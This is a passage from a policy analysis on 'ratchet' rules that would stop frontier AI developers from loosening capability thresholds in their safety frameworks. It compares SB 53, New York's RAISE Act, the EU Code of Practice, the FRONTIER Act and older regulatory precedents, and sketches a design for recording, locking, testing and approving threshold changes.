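The air-conditioner case is the best evidence that the party bound by a ratchet should not choose when the ratchet takes effect. Publication works fairly well as a trigger because it is public and has a date, but the motor standard shows that an agency can still avoid triggering the ratchet by waiting to publish. A safer trigger would be an event the party can't delay, or a deadline after which the ratchet applies whether or not the party has acted.

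The exceptions in the water law suggest a way to correct mistakes without giving up the ratchet. Each one depends on facts about the plant or the river that others can check, and the floor limits the damage if an official is too generous. The appliance law has no such exceptions, which may be one reason DOE has looked for ways around it. It can't be the only reason, since many of the officials involved opposed the standards on principle. Two laws are too few to show that exceptions make a ratchet last longer.

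A ratchet also needs to cover the other ways of loosening a standard. Under the water law, a change of test method does not justify a looser limit. The appliance law is less complete, so the main disputes of 2025 were about which products and standards it covered. In banking, supervisors could become more lenient while the text of the rules stayed the same, which is difficult for any written rule to prevent.

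All of these rules also leave someone able to loosen them. Congress can repeal the water and appliance laws, and governments can renegotiate or leave a trade agreement. A ratchet is therefore less rigid than it sounds. It moves the decision to people who have to make it openly and who usually have less to gain from it. Congress did not provide this safeguard in 2018, though, because the banks that wanted a higher threshold could lobby it directly.

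### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference between these fields and AI is measurement. An inspector can measure the suspended solids in a sample of river water, and a laboratory can run an air conditioner and calculate its rating. Two competent people will get similar results. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how much an AI model would help a novice make a weapon, so there is more room to dispute whether a threshold has gone up or down.

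How well a provision would transfer to AI depends partly on how mature the field's tests are. The water law can exclude new test methods as grounds for a looser limit with little harm, because its tests are mature and a better one will rarely show that the old limit was badly wrong. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are much newer, and some will turn out to measure the wrong thing. If a rule for AI excluded every new test method, it would block honest corrections as well as changes made for the developer's convenience.

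Another difference is who writes the standard. Public agencies, not the companies they regulate, write discharge permits and appliance efficiency standards, so the ratchet binds an agency that has to explain itself and that people can take to court. AI developers write their own thresholds and can profit from loosening them, which gives them a stronger motive to do so than a regulator has. They can also respond to a ratchet by writing a weaker standard in the first place. DOE can't do this because it has to aim for the largest improvement in efficiency that is technically feasible and economically justified, whereas developers have no similar duty when they write voluntary frameworks.

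The timescales also differ. Manufacturers had five years between the publication of the air-conditioner standard and the date they had to comply, and the court case took about two and a half years. The 13 standard therefore survived before any manufacturer had sold a unit under the weaker one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. If a court had taken as long as the Second Circuit, the model would have been on sale for years before the ruling.

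## What do current AI laws require when a framework or a threshold changes?

None of the main AI laws enacted so far contains a ratchet for capability thresholds. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, a developer may raise a threshold that one of its current models has already met. The laws differ in what the developer must then disclose and in whether a regulator can still object to the model.

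| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do after raising a threshold | Does the change free the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | In force, voluntary to sign | Write a changelog and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
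| FRONTIER Act | A federal bill, not passed | Publish a justification within 30 days | Yes, though an outside assessor may object if the developer is very large |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

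The law does not define a material modification or set any standard for the justification. The company doesn't have to give evidence, state whether the change loosens or tightens the framework, or get anyone's approval. These omissions were deliberate, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for one of the bill's last hearings, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

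Suppose the developer of model M from the first section is large enough for SB 53 to apply. In August, it could not show that M was below the weapons threshold. It raises the threshold on 20 September and starts selling M without the extra safeguards on 1 October. It complies with SB 53 as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change by 20 October, when M will have been on sale for 19 days.

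If the developer had released M with the same safeguards before raising the threshold, it would have broken the law, because it would not have been following its own framework on 1 October.

Outsiders might learn of the change before 20 October. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the other steps it took under its framework. A careful reader could notice that M's report referred to a threshold missing from the published framework. But the company may redact the report or the framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so it might be able to withhold the details of a weapons test.

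#### Misleading justifications

The ban on false statements may be the most useful provision against a disguised loosening. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk or whether it is following its framework. If M's developer wrote that it had "clarified" its weapons threshold when the change had released M from the safeguards, California's attorney general could argue that the justification was misleading.

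The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It could also avoid the problem with a vague statement such as "We updated our thresholds to reflect our current understanding of the risk", which is probably true but gives readers almost no information. Zhu found no sign that companies had become more open about their revisions after SB 53 took effect.

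#### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, but even that would not have deterred the developer in the previous example, which stood to save $40 million by avoiding a delay. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or thirty.

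Employees have some protection if they report a dangerous change, even a lawful one. If staff who manage the risk of serious incidents tell the attorney general or a federal authority that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for it. They need reasonable cause to believe this but do not have to show that the company broke a rule. An engineer who thought M was dangerous could therefore report the September edit to the attorney general, who would learn about it early but could not reverse it under SB 53.

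#### Could a developer bind itself?

SB 53 may let a developer create an enforceable ratchet for itself. The law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it revises the framework, and to comply with the framework. If M's developer had written in its framework that it would never raise a threshold for a covered system, raising the threshold for M would arguably have violated the law.

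The developer could try to delete that promise first and then raise the threshold. To prevent this, the promise would also have to apply to its own deletion. No court has decided whether such a clause would be enforceable, and a company has little reason to write one if its competitors don't have to do the same.

The legal effect of a promise also depends on which document it is in. Some companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have a separate framework for regulators. If one of them breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it may still be following the framework it published under SB 53. But it could break the rule against misleading statements if it kept claiming to follow the voluntary policy.

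### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators first passed would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have avoided this prohibition by raising its own threshold, because the prohibition did not depend on the developer's framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law instead.

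A large developer in New York will have to publish a framework, follow it and justify material changes within 30 days. As in California, it may raise a threshold that one of its models has already met. The penalties are somewhat higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The EU

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk regardless of their own frameworks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

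A company that signs must assess its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed properly. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. Within five business days of confirming the update, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

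The AI Office may therefore know about a raised threshold weeks before Californians do. The public may learn less under the Code, though, because it requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A larger difference from California is that the EU also tests the risk itself. Under the Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Even if M's developer raised its weapons threshold in September and described the change honestly in the changelog, the AI Office could still conclude that M was too dangerous to sell without the safeguards. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,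 whichever is higher.

This makes the EU's rules the hardest of the three to escape by editing a framework. They still aren't a ratchet, because the Commission has to show that the risk is unacceptable, not just that the developer raised the threshold. The developer writes its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and it knows far more about the model than the regulator does. The Commission's power to fine these developers began only in August 2026, so it is not yet clear how willing it will be to overrule them.

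### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. By early December, it had not become law and its sponsors were rewriting it.

#### What the July text requires

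The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duties. The lowest covers any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the revenue figure is $5 billion and the spending figure is $10 billion.

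The bill would require large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and justify a material modification within 30 days. It goes further than SB 53 by defining a material modification as a significant change, including one to how the developer assesses, reduces or manages catastrophic risk. Raising a capability threshold would almost certainly qualify. An Under Secretary of Commerce would set more precise criteria.

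The July text has no rule against raising a threshold for a covered system. It has three checks that could limit the effect of a higher threshold, but each has a gap.

The first is an annual audit by a third party. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. For M, the auditor would compare the October release with the framework in force at the time, which already had the higher threshold. Although the audit would catch a developer that ignored its current rules, it would miss one that changed those rules before a release.

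The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for frameworks, covering how developers identify thresholds and update the framework. These could include limits on raising a threshold, but the bill leaves that choice to the Under Secretary, who could also loosen the requirements later.

Very large developers would face a stronger check, because each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer cannot change that standard by editing its framework, so an assessor could report that M's new threshold was too high.

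The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether this was enough. The July text penalises a developer that fails to respond or misrepresents its response, but it does not clearly penalise one that responds inadequately. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action was mandatory.

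The assessor might also be slow to notice the change. It would have to report at least every six months, and send an extra report within seven days if "new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes to a frontier model" had undermined its earlier conclusions. That list does not include a change to the framework. An assessor could reasonably treat such a change as new information, but it would be simpler for the bill to include it.

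#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer's framework did not treat it as dangerous. An assessor that found such a risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison.

These orders would expire unless renewed. A provisional order would last for up to 45 days and a final one for 90, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. The government would therefore have to justify keeping an order in place, whereas a ratchet rule would require the developer to justify loosening a commitment. Expiry may be the right default when an official can shut down a product, but it helps little when a model's danger is serious and not imminent.

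#### Competitors' models

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk may also help a developer that wants to rely on a rival's weak safeguards. The July text covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". If a rival already sold a model that gave the same help as M, M's developer could argue that the help was already publicly available.

Another clause supports the opposite conclusion. It excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's AI model does not count as a source. SB 53 has the same exclusion without the words "not publicly available", so it supports this argument less.

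#### Penalties and false statements

The federal penalty is also up to $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. The order of events would matter even more than in California, since a developer that changed its framework before releasing M would owe nothing.

The ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only knowingly misleading statements in the reports that developers publish when they release a model. The justification for a modified framework is not one of those reports, so a developer that misdescribed a loosened threshold in it would not break this rule, but could still face action under general laws against deception.

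#### State laws and the rewrite

The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. A summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state laws that the bill would override.

A state ratchet rule might still have survived, because a ban on raising a threshold is not a duty to disclose something, hire an auditor or report an incident. Developers would probably argue that the ban regulated the same frameworks as the transparency provisions, and a court might agree.

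On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and cosponsor, published a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the revised bill would turn this part into a minimum standard, so states could keep or pass stronger protections. That would make a state ratchet rule much safer. The sponsors had not released the full text by 29 November, so other provisions may also have changed.

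The FRONTIER Act has little time left in this Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) reported on 24 November that Obernolte and other House Republicans hoped to pass a summer AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. That bill may be the broader Great American AI Act, because it would fund a federal AI standards centre, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not include. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) confirmed on 2 December that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

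Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave Democrats a mandate to act on AI, but find it unclear what form the party's legislation will take.

### Who can move a coverage line?

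A developer can also escape these duties if someone raises the law's coverage line.

| Law | Coverage line | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for most duties | The California legislature |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Computing power and a training cost of $100 million | A state agency for computing power; the legislature for cost |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member states object |
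| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and spending for heavier duties | The Under Secretary, upwards only; Congress in either direction |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | The director of the National Security Agency |

#### California's two bills

California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, set two thresholds. According to *SB 1047* (2024), the same Assembly committee's analysis of the June version, the bill covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a new state agency would have updated the operations threshold each year. The cost threshold was in the statute, so only the legislature could have changed it.

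Fixing the cost threshold protected smaller companies from an ambitious regulator, but it could also have loosened the law without anyone deciding to. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could use twice as many operations before reaching the threshold. The agency could have lowered the computing figure, but models that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt.

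SB 1047 also treated developers' own rules differently. It would have required a developer to send the agency any change to its safety protocol within ten business days. More importantly, it would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, even if the developer had raised the threshold in its protocol.

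SB 53 leaves it to the legislature to change which developers and models the law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature doesn't have to follow its advice. In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered.

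An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. The Assembly committee lists the removal of that power among the changes made to the bill to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for coverage from $100 million to $500 million.

#### The EU

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold as technology changes, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change.

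The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold as having systemic risk. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months, and it must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

This is the closest to a ratchet of all the provisions in force. A covered party can get relief only with new evidence, and a public body decides whether that evidence is good enough, as with the exceptions in US water law. But the designation determines whether the Act's stricter rules apply to a model. It does not stop the developer from changing the capability thresholds in its framework.

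#### A line that an agency can only raise

The FRONTIER Act would be closer to a ratchet in reverse. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, and would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. Only Congress could lower a threshold to cover more developers.

There is a reasonable argument for barring the Under Secretary from lowering the threshold. An agency that can lower its own threshold can expand its powers without anyone's approval, and small developers would not know whether they might suddenly have to comply. But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, which is usually a reason to lower the threshold. And if the Under Secretary raised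 the threshold too far, they could not lower it again.

The bill would limit the harm from a threshold increase by delaying it until at least 180 days after publication and applying it only to obligations that arise from then on. A developer that owed an audit before the change would still have to complete it, but would not owe the next one if it was no longer covered.

#### Executive Order 14409

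President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order uses a capability threshold to define which AI models it covers. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

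A developer cannot raise this threshold, but the arrangement that the order calls for is voluntary. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. The order states that its section on this arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

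The government could change the threshold without the public knowing, because the testing process is classified. It may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, but secrecy also means that outsiders could not tell whether a model was no longer covered because officials had changed the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It adds that the administration has been willing to act more forcefully and required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through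 the bill's emergency orders.

The order was narrower than an earlier draft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected.

### Could older laws reach a broken promise?

Even without an AI law, a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived someone. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would preserve general state laws that do not target AI developers.

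#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC could plausibly act against a company that advertised a weapons filter it had quietly switched off. It would be much harder to act against a company that openly weakened its framework, because the company's current statements would be true.

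The FTC has sometimes gone further with privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to the old data, and the company settled.

This resembles a ratchet rule for covered systems. Gateway could change its promise for future customers, but the FTC held the company to the promise in force when it collected each existing customer's information. By analogy, a developer might have to keep its old threshold for a model that had already met it.

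The analogy is imperfect, though. Gateway's change harmed its own customers, who had given the company something in reliance on its promise. The people most at risk from a loosened weapons threshold are mostly not the developer's customers and may never have read its framework. Customers might even prefer a model with fewer restrictions. The FTC would also have to show that the change caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which is difficult when the injury is a small chance of a catastrophe. And because Gateway settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

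#### Securities law

Investors can sue a private or publicly traded company that misleads them about something important when they buy or sell its securities. An investor might argue that a developer's safety promises made its shares look less risky than they were.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the main part of the anti-fraud rule, investors cannot sue over a pure omission but can sue over a half-truth, a statement made misleading by what the company left out. A changelog that described every tightened commitment and left out the loosened ones might count as a half-truth. A company that published no account of its changes, as xAI has done, would be harder to sue on this ground, which gives companies a reason to disclose less.

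The wording of the promise would matter too. Courts often treat vague or aspirational statements as too general for investors to rely on, so "we aim to reduce risk to an acceptable level" is unlikely to support a claim. "We will not release a model that meets this threshold without these safeguards" is specific enough to be false, so a company that changes "will" to "may" also reduces its risk of being sued.

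The biggest obstacle is that investors usually have to show a loss. Raising a threshold lets a company sell its model sooner, which may increase the value of its shares. The shares are likely to fall only if the change becomes a scandal or the model contributes to a disaster, and a lawsuit at that point would come too late to keep the safeguards in place.

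## How would a ratchet rule for capability thresholds work?

Nobody appears to have published a complete ratchet rule for capability thresholds, but parts of one exist. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that want to follow the EU's Code of Practice. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a policy analyst's draft of a federal statute that would make large developers publish frameworks. Neither contains a ratchet, but both have useful provisions on records and reporting. The seven steps below combine these provisions with ideas from other laws and fill the gaps.

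| Step | What happens | Published or new? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The developer files the framework, test, score and safeguards when a model becomes covered | Mostly published; filing the framework's text is new |
| 2. Lock | The rule protects that model, its relatives or the whole threshold | Partial precedents; the choice between them is new |
| 3. Direction test | A revision passes freely if no covered model loses coverage or protection | New |
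| 4. Exceptions | A revision that fails the test can still pass for one of three reasons | Adapted from US water law and METR's template |
| 5. Notice | The developer announces the change, and the stricter version applies until someone decides | Notice is published; the interim rule is new for AI |
| 6. Approval | A board, auditor, regulator or court decides | Published for other decisions, such as releases |
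| 7. Consequence | An unapproved loosening has no effect, and acting on it is a breach | Penalties are published; the rest is new |

### What to record

A model would become covered when its developer can no longer rule the capability out, and the developer would file a record with someone outside the company that day. Developers already announce such findings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several said in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings or might have crossed a threshold.

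The record would contain the framework's exact text, the test with its prompts and tools, the score, and the safeguards. METR's template already has developers keep descriptions of their tests, results and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Ball would treat a model first reaching a threshold as a "critical safety incident", like the theft of unreleased weights. Each framework would have to specify whom the developer notifies of such incidents and how soon. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended the bill that became SB 53 to require developers to disclose when a model exceeded their thresholds. The final law instead requires a summary of the risk assessments and their results.

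The developer would also keep a working copy of the model, because comparing two versions of a test requires running the same model on both.

The record should list the safeguards in use as well as those the framework requires. For GPT-6 Astra, a list of the required ones would be nearly empty, because OpenAI's framework has little detail on Critical models. If the record also listed what OpenAI did to protect Astra, outsiders could compare that with the company's next framework.

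### What to lock

Suppose a framework requires a weapons filter on any model that scores 50 per cent or more on a biology exam (all the figures are invented). Model A scores 62 in March, and in April the developer proposes to raise the threshold to 70. In June it finishes B, a successor that it built from A, which scores 65. In July it finishes C, which it trained from scratch, and C scores 68. If the threshold rises to 70, the models that still need the filter depend on what the rule locks:

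| What the rule locks | A (62) | B (65) | C (68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No filter | No filter | No filter |
| A alone | Filter | No filter | No filter |
| A and models made from it | Filter | Filter | No filter |
| The threshold for all models | Filter | Filter | Filter |

Locking A alone achieves little. The developer can withdraw A in June and sell B, which is more capable and has no filter.

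Extending the lock to A's descendants requires a definition of "descendant." Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's bill, before legislators amended it, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That test is clear, but other cases are harder. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine that a covered model helps discover a better design, which the developer then uses to train a new model. They ask whether the new model should also be covered, and what should happen if people contributed to the discovery too. They are discussing laws that use computing power as a trigger, but a ratchet would have the same problem. As developers use AI for more of their research, almost every new model could count as a descendant of an old one.

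Locking the threshold for all models avoids disputes about whether a new model descends from an earlier one. But if the test turns out to be poor, the developer will need an exception before it can correct the threshold for any future model.

A compromise is to lock A, anything made from A, and any later model from the same developer that does at least as well as A on the same test. This would cover B and C but not a new model that scored 55, so the developer would keep some freedom to correct the threshold. METR's template contains a similar idea for biological and chemical weapons. It names three models whose developers had treated them as possibly dangerous (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) and presumes that any model with similar scores on biological tests has reached the same level.

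### The direction test

The rule also needs a way to tell tightening from loosening. A revision would pass freely if it met two conditions for every model that the rule protects:

1. If the old text covers the model, the new text covers it too.
2. The safeguards that the new text requires for the model are at least as strong as the old ones.

Let O be the set of protected models that the old text covers and N the set that the new text covers. Let s_old(m) and s_new(m) be the strength of the safeguards for model m under the old and new texts. The revision passes if O ⊆ N and s_new(m) ≥ s_old(m) for every m in O.

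Raising the threshold to 70 fails because the framework would no longer cover A. Lowering it to 40 passes immediately, and so does adding a second filter. Most other ways of loosening a commitment also fail. If the developer exempts business customers or deletes biological weapons from the framework, A loses coverage. If the developer changes "will" to "may", A's safeguards become weaker. The rule should also treat each use of a competitor clause as a revision.

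The developer could not make up for loosening a commitment in one place by tightening it in another. Anthropic's 2026 edit changed its higher weapons threshold to require more help from the model but less damage from the weapon. The edit would pass the direction test only if every protected model that met the old wording also met the new wording.

Safeguards are harder to rank than scores. It isn't obvious whether a filter that blocks 95 per cent of weapons requests is stronger than an identity check on every user. When the comparison is this unclear, the developer should have to apply for an exception to make the revision.

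The test also has a loophole. If A is the only protected model, the developer can raise the threshold from 50 to 60, because A scored 62 and would still qualify. This is harmless unless the developer is training another model that it expects to score 55, which the higher threshold would exempt. The rule should therefore treat models in training as protected too, based on their most recent scores.

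*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a ratchet that works in the opposite direction, with rules built into AI chips that could only become more permissive. This would protect chip owners from whoever writes the rules later, whereas a ratchet on capability thresholds protects the public from developers who would loosen their commitments. According to the paper, one drawback of the chip ratchet is that it could stop officials from adding an enforcement method they later turned out to need. A capability ratchet avoids this problem because developers can still tighten their rules, but it needs exceptions for rules that were made too strict by mistake.

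### When the test changes

So far, the exam has stayed the same. Suppose the developer has now tested A and B and wants to replace the exam as well. A score of 62 on one exam means nothing on another, so someone has to run both models on the new exam before applying the direction test:

| Version | Threshold | A's score | B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 62 | 65 | Both covered |
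| Higher threshold, same exam | 70 | 62 | 65 | Fails: neither is covered |
| Same threshold, harder exam | 50 | 44 | 47 | Fails: neither is covered |
| Lower threshold, harder exam | 45 | 44 | 47 | Fails: A is no longer covered |
| Higher threshold, easier exam | 70 | 74 | 78 | Passes: both are covered |

Anyone who compared only the thresholds would misjudge the last three revisions. Keeping the threshold at 50 and lowering it to 45 both release A, although the first looks neutral and the second looks stricter. Raising it to 70 with the easier exam releases neither model, although it looks looser.

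The developer needs to score both models on both exams. If it published only A's 62 on the old exam and B's 47 on the new one, readers might conclude that B was less capable.

Both exams also have to be run under the same conditions. A developer could make A look weaker by running the new exam without good prompts and tools. An outside tester should run both exams more than once, using the best methods available. If A's score of 44 could be off by two points in either direction, its true score could be 45 or higher, so A should stay covered.

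An automated exam is easy to re-run, but repeating a laboratory trial with volunteers might take months. For slow tests like this, the old finding could stand unless the developer paid for a new trial.

### Exceptions and the waiting time

A revision that fails the direction test may still be justified. Three exceptions would cover most honest corrections. Like the exceptions in US water law, each would allow only as much loosening as the evidence supports.

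The first is a proven error in the test. Suppose A's exam had 100 questions, and outside reviewers find the answers to 15 of them in A's training data. A got 14 of the 15 right. Without those questions, its score is 48 out of 85, or 56 per cent. The developer should correct the error, but A is still above 50, and the error doesn't justify a threshold of 70.

New evidence about the danger could also justify changing the threshold. Under METR's presumption, a model with similar scores counts as dangerous unless the developer shows otherwise with later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps people. If studies of several models showed that the exam exaggerated the danger, raising the threshold would be reasonable.

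The remaining exception is equivalent protection, which would let a developer replace the filter if outside testers found that the replacement worked at least as well against the same attacks. METR's template suggests that weapons safeguards should withstand thousands of hours of deliberate attacks without yielding a universal jailbreak.

High costs or a missed deadline would not justify an exception. A competitor's release would not justify one either, because the developer rarely knows enough about the competitor's safeguards to compare them with its own. A regulator that could inspect both companies might reasonably be allowed to grant an exception in response to a competitor's release.

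The developer would have to announce a proposed loosening before it took effect, and publish its evidence for the change and a list of the models that would lose coverage or protection. This goes further than Zhu's enumeration duty, which applies to revisions a developer has already made. Sixty days' notice would give outsiders time to examine most changes. Details that might help someone build a weapon could go only to the approver.

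Until the approver decides, the stricter version of each commitment would apply. If the developer's proposal raises the exam threshold but adds a trial with volunteers, A would keep its filter and undergo the trial. Without this provision, the developer could announce the change, release A the next day and argue about the change for the next two months.

Under the interim rule, if the approver takes six months to decide, the developer has to use the filter for that whole time, even if the developer turns out to be right. Approvers should therefore have to decide within a set time, perhaps 90 days, and give reasons. If they miss the deadline, the old version should stay in force, since otherwise a developer could get a change through by overwhelming them with paperwork.

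### Who should approve a loosening?

No candidate is both fully independent and well informed:

| Approver | Who pays or appoints it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Shareholders, a trust or a foundation | Knows the company and can act in days | Has a stake in the company's success |
| Auditor that the developer chooses | The developer | Technical skill | Can lose the client by refusing |
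| Auditor that a regulator assigns | Developers, through a common fee | Technical skill with less pressure to please | Depends on the regulator choosing well |
| Regulator | The government | Earns nothing from a release | May lack experts and can change with an election |
| Court | The government | Judges don't depend on either side | Slow, and relies on other people's expertise |

#### Boards

OpenAI already involves part of its board in safety decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders cannot tell from the word "may" which decisions the committee will see, so a ratchet rule would need to use "must" instead.

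Even a conscientious board has divided loyalties. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that they briefly fell below their initial price. Directors of a listed company know that delaying a release may hurt the share price, while the public benefit of keeping a filter is hard to see. Board approval is still worth requiring because it makes particular people responsible for the change, but it shouldn't be enough on its own.

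#### Auditors

An outside auditor is more independent of the company, but a developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. Critics raised this among other objections to a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reported that the draft would have let developers pay their evaluators and would not have set common licensing standards for them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then said the company would propose measures to stop developers from seeking out the least strict auditor.

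The July text of the FRONTIER Act has stronger protections. To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. It would also have a reason to be strict, because it could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

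The developer would still hire the assessor, though, and there would be few clients. *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act* estimates that the bill's top tier contains roughly five companies. If an assessor worked for all five, angering one might put a fifth of its income at risk. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning assessors and paying them from a fee on all the developers.

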